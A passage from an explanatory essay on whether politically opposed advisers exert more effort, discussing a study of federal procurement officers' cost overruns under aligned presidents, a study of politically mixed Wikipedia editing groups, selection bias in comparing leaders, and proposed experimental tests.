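| Contracts | Average overrun | Reduction when the president is from the officer's party | Reduction as a share of the average overrun |
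|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.6% | 1.1 points | 6% |
| Below 25,000 dollars | 11.6% | 0.4 points (could be chance) | 3% |
| 25,000 dollars or more | 28.2% | 1.8 points | 6% |
| Overruns easier to predict | 8.0% | 0.8 points | 10% |
| Overruns harder to predict | 29.0% | 1.3 points | 4% |

Spenkuch and colleagues take the larger effects on big and unpredictable contracts as a sign that effort matters, because such contracts need more attention. The comparison by size supports this, but the comparison by predictability is less clear. The effect is larger for unpredictable contracts in percentage points, but as a share of the usual overrun it is less than half as large as for predictable ones.

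Among contracts planned to last about five months or more, alignment also reduced delays by about 4 per cent of the average delay. The effect on overruns was about the same when Obama succeeded Bush as when Trump succeeded Obama, so the effect is not due to one party's officers or one unpopular president. Before each change of president, officers about to become aligned with the president and those about to lose that alignment showed no difference in trend.

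### Did the officers lose their motivation?

Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that managers give an officer harder work when the president is from the opposing party, which could make her do worse. Officers handled about as many contracts under an opposed president as under one from their own party, and the contracts were similar in size, length and difficulty. Good results also didn't matter more for promotion when an officer and the president belonged to the same party.

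They think the most likely explanation is morale: people put less effort into their work when they don't believe in what the government is doing. Their evidence comes from 5.6 million responses to a survey of federal employees. The survey is anonymous and doesn't ask about party, so they estimated each person's chance of being a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. Among civil servants, 56 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men were Democrats. Under Democratic presidents, employees in groups with many Democrats were more willing to make an extra effort and more likely to call their work important.

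This evidence is weaker than the evidence on overruns. Women and members of minorities may like or dislike working under a particular president for reasons unrelated to their party. Employees who shared the president's party also reported slightly more useful feedback from their supervisors, so part of the improvement may come from better management.

### Why managing contracts differs from giving advice

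A procurement officer selects suppliers and checks that they deliver. She does not advise the government on whether to buy, and the president does not change a policy because of what she finds. She therefore lacks both motives that make a mismatched adviser work harder in the models. Unlike Che and Kartik's adviser, she has nobody to persuade, and unlike Dur and Swank's, she carries out a decision already made.

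The study is more relevant to both models' assumption that advisers with different views care equally about the result. In Dur and Swank's numerical example, an adviser with different views loses his whole advantage if he cares 5 per cent less about the tunnel than a like-minded one. The procurement results suggest that such a loss of interest is realistic, but they don't show how large it would be for an adviser, because a reduction in overruns can't be converted into units of research. A typical contract was worth about 19,000 dollars and lasted under four months.

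Hiring someone who disagrees also differs from inheriting him. An official who ends up working for a president he disagrees with may feel that nothing he does will matter. If a minister appoints an engineer because he doubts her plans, the engineer has reason to think she will listen, and he chose to take the job. His morale might therefore suffer less than the officers' did. It could also suffer more, since an adviser is closer to the policies he dislikes. Spenkuch and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on morale among supervisors than among ordinary employees, though the difference could be due to chance.

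A minister may want a sceptic to examine the case for a tunnel. Once she has decided to build it, she has no use for his doubts and some reason to worry that he will lack enthusiasm for the work. The procurement study supports giving the construction to people who want the tunnel, provided somebody else still checks their figures.

### Politically mixed groups on Wikipedia

The most favourable evidence for political difference comes from Wikipedia. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) studied about 233,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science, and found that articles tended to be better when their editors' political leanings varied more.

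The researchers measured an editor's leaning by comparing how much text he had added to articles about American conservatism and to articles about American liberalism. An editor scores +1 if he writes only for the conservative pages, −1 if he writes only for the liberal ones, and near 0 if he writes equally for both or hardly at all. The score measures interest in a subject, so a liberal who mostly adds criticism to conservative pages would count as a conservative. Among 28 editors who named their party in a survey, the correlation between party and score was 0.35.

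An algorithm trained on ratings by Wikipedia's own editors rated the articles on a six-step scale from "stub" to "featured article". It gave the same rating as the editors 63 per cent of the time and was within one step 91 per cent of the time. Its ratings are based on features of the text, so they can reflect how thorough and well organised an article is, but not whether it is true.

For political articles, a one-unit increase in the variance of the editors' leanings multiplies the odds of a higher rating by almost 19, compared with about 2 for social issues and for science. Leanings are scored from −1 to +1, so one unit is the difference between a group that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles is only 0.04. An increase of that size in a group's variance raises the odds of a higher rating by about 12 per cent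 for political articles and by 2 or 3 per cent for the others. An increase of 0.25, as when a group of centrists becomes one split evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, would roughly double the odds for a political article.

Shi and colleagues also used software to measure the length, vocabulary and hostility of editors' discussions about each article. Mixed groups argued more, but about fewer subjects and with less hostility. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. Many editors said they disliked having to convince stubborn opponents of things they thought obvious. One described a bitter conflict over a page on homosexuality but admitted that the article had improved.

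### What Wikipedia can teach somebody who hires one adviser

Wikipedia's editors are more like the two advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model than like a single adviser, because both sides contribute, they can check each other's sources, and neither can win by hiding what the other is able to find. The benefit also came from balance, as articles were worse when the group editing them leaned to one side on average. Editors who tried alone to correct a page that a like-minded group controlled told Shi and colleagues of more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans. A minister who adds one opponent to a team of loyalists may get this kind of conflict rather than productive disagreement.

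The study gives some support to the idea that people work hard to persuade. Shi and colleagues mention an editor who spent an estimated 15 hours a week protecting Hillary Clinton's page from vandals, and suggest that neutral people may prefer to spend their time elsewhere. But partisans may work hard because they care more about politics, whether or not anyone disagrees with them. A test of Che and Kartik's argument would have to check whether the same editor does more research when he faces opponents than when he works with people who agree with him.

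The Wikipedia editors chose their own articles. People who choose to work with opponents may be unusually patient or skilled, and a good article on an important subject may attract a wider range of editors. The researchers allowed for an article's length and the number of edits and editors, but they accept that mixed groups formed at random might do no better than uniform ones. The political articles also had about 80 editors on average, who decided together what to publish, whereas a minister has to decide alone after hearing one person who may know much more than she does.

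Kao and Ji found that congressional offices with more diversity in ethnicity, gender, education or earlier work also tended to produce more bills. However, the difference in output between a fairly uniform office and a fairly diverse one was less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, and none of the four measures concerned political views.

### Why comparing leaders can mislead

None of these studies measures how hard a political adviser investigates when his views differ from his employer's. The laboratory experiments on biased experts by Montanari and Nunnari and by Charness and colleagues don't measure this either. They tested how well people choose between biased sources, which bears on Calvert's argument, but the experimenters decided how much each source knew, so no expert had to work for his information.

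Comparing leaders who hired opponents with leaders who hired allies does not by itself fill this gap, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose that careful leaders decide correctly 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent, whoever advises them. Half of the careful leaders hire opponents, but only a tenth of the careless ones do. If there are equal numbers of careful and careless leaders, those with opposing advisers will be right 77 per cent of the time and those with allies 67 per cent. Opposing advisers would appear to add about ten points, even though the choice of adviser has no effect in this example.

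The error can also make opponents' advice look worse than it is. A minister without a majority may have to bring in people from other parties, and she will probably also face harder decisions and more obstruction. A further complication is who accepts the job. Dur and Swank argue that an adviser whose views are far from the politician's has more to gain from the post.

Even if all politicians were equally careful, their choices would still mislead an observer. For example, three politicians in Ilinov and colleagues' model could face the same research costs as before and each hire the best possible adviser.

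| How sure the politician is at the start | How sure her best adviser is | How often she is right with him | How often she would be right with a like-minded adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 67% | 92.25% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 96.3% | 95% |

An observer cannot see the last column, because each politician hired only one adviser. He would see that the third politician, whose adviser differs from her, is right 6.3 percentage points more often than the first, whose adviser agrees with her. The disagreement accounts for only 1.3 of those points, and the other 5 arise because the third politician faced an easier question. The observer might credit the disagreement with the whole difference unless he knew how sure each politician was before she asked for advice, which politicians seldom record honestly.

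Research on foreign policy advisers has the same problem. Presidents chose the advisers in Myers's three historical cases, and leaders chose the defence ministers in Malis's data from 58 countries. Researchers can use Malis's data to show that leaders change their appointments before elections, but to compare the quality of decisions under different ministers, they must also ask why each leader chose her minister.

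### How to test whether disagreement produces effort

Researchers can avoid the selection problem if something other than the leader's choice changes how far her views are from her adviser's. Elections did this for the procurement officers. The laws on party balance might do it for federal agencies, because they force a president to appoint people she would otherwise have passed over. But she still chooses which member of the other party to appoint, and the appointees usually make decisions rather than advise her. An adviser with a fixed term would provide a better test, because a new minister would inherit him from her predecessor. Researchers could then compare how many studies he commissions and how much evidence he cites before and after the change of minister.

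Effects on effort should be easier to detect than effects on decisions, because the models predict that they are much larger. Suppose one adviser is right 92.25 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a researcher would need about 2,500 comparable decisions from each. Few governments make that many, and for some decisions nobody will ever know which choice was right. In the example of Che and Kartik's model where the politician sees all the findings, the adviser with a different opinion finds evidence 34 per cent of the time and the like-minded one 25 per cent. About 370 investigations by each kind of adviser would be enough to detect that difference.

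A laboratory experiment could manage this number, and it could separate differences of opinion from differences of preference, which party labels mix together. The experimenter would randomly pair people as politician and adviser, charge each adviser for a chance to find evidence, and show every finding to both. Some advisers would disagree with the politician about the facts but earn the most when the decision was right. Others would share her view of the facts but earn more when she chose a higher number. Che and Kartik predict that only the first group will buy more evidence than like-minded advisers do. If the second group bought as much as the first, the extra effort would have to come from something other than the hope of persuading her, such as a general dislike of losing an argument.
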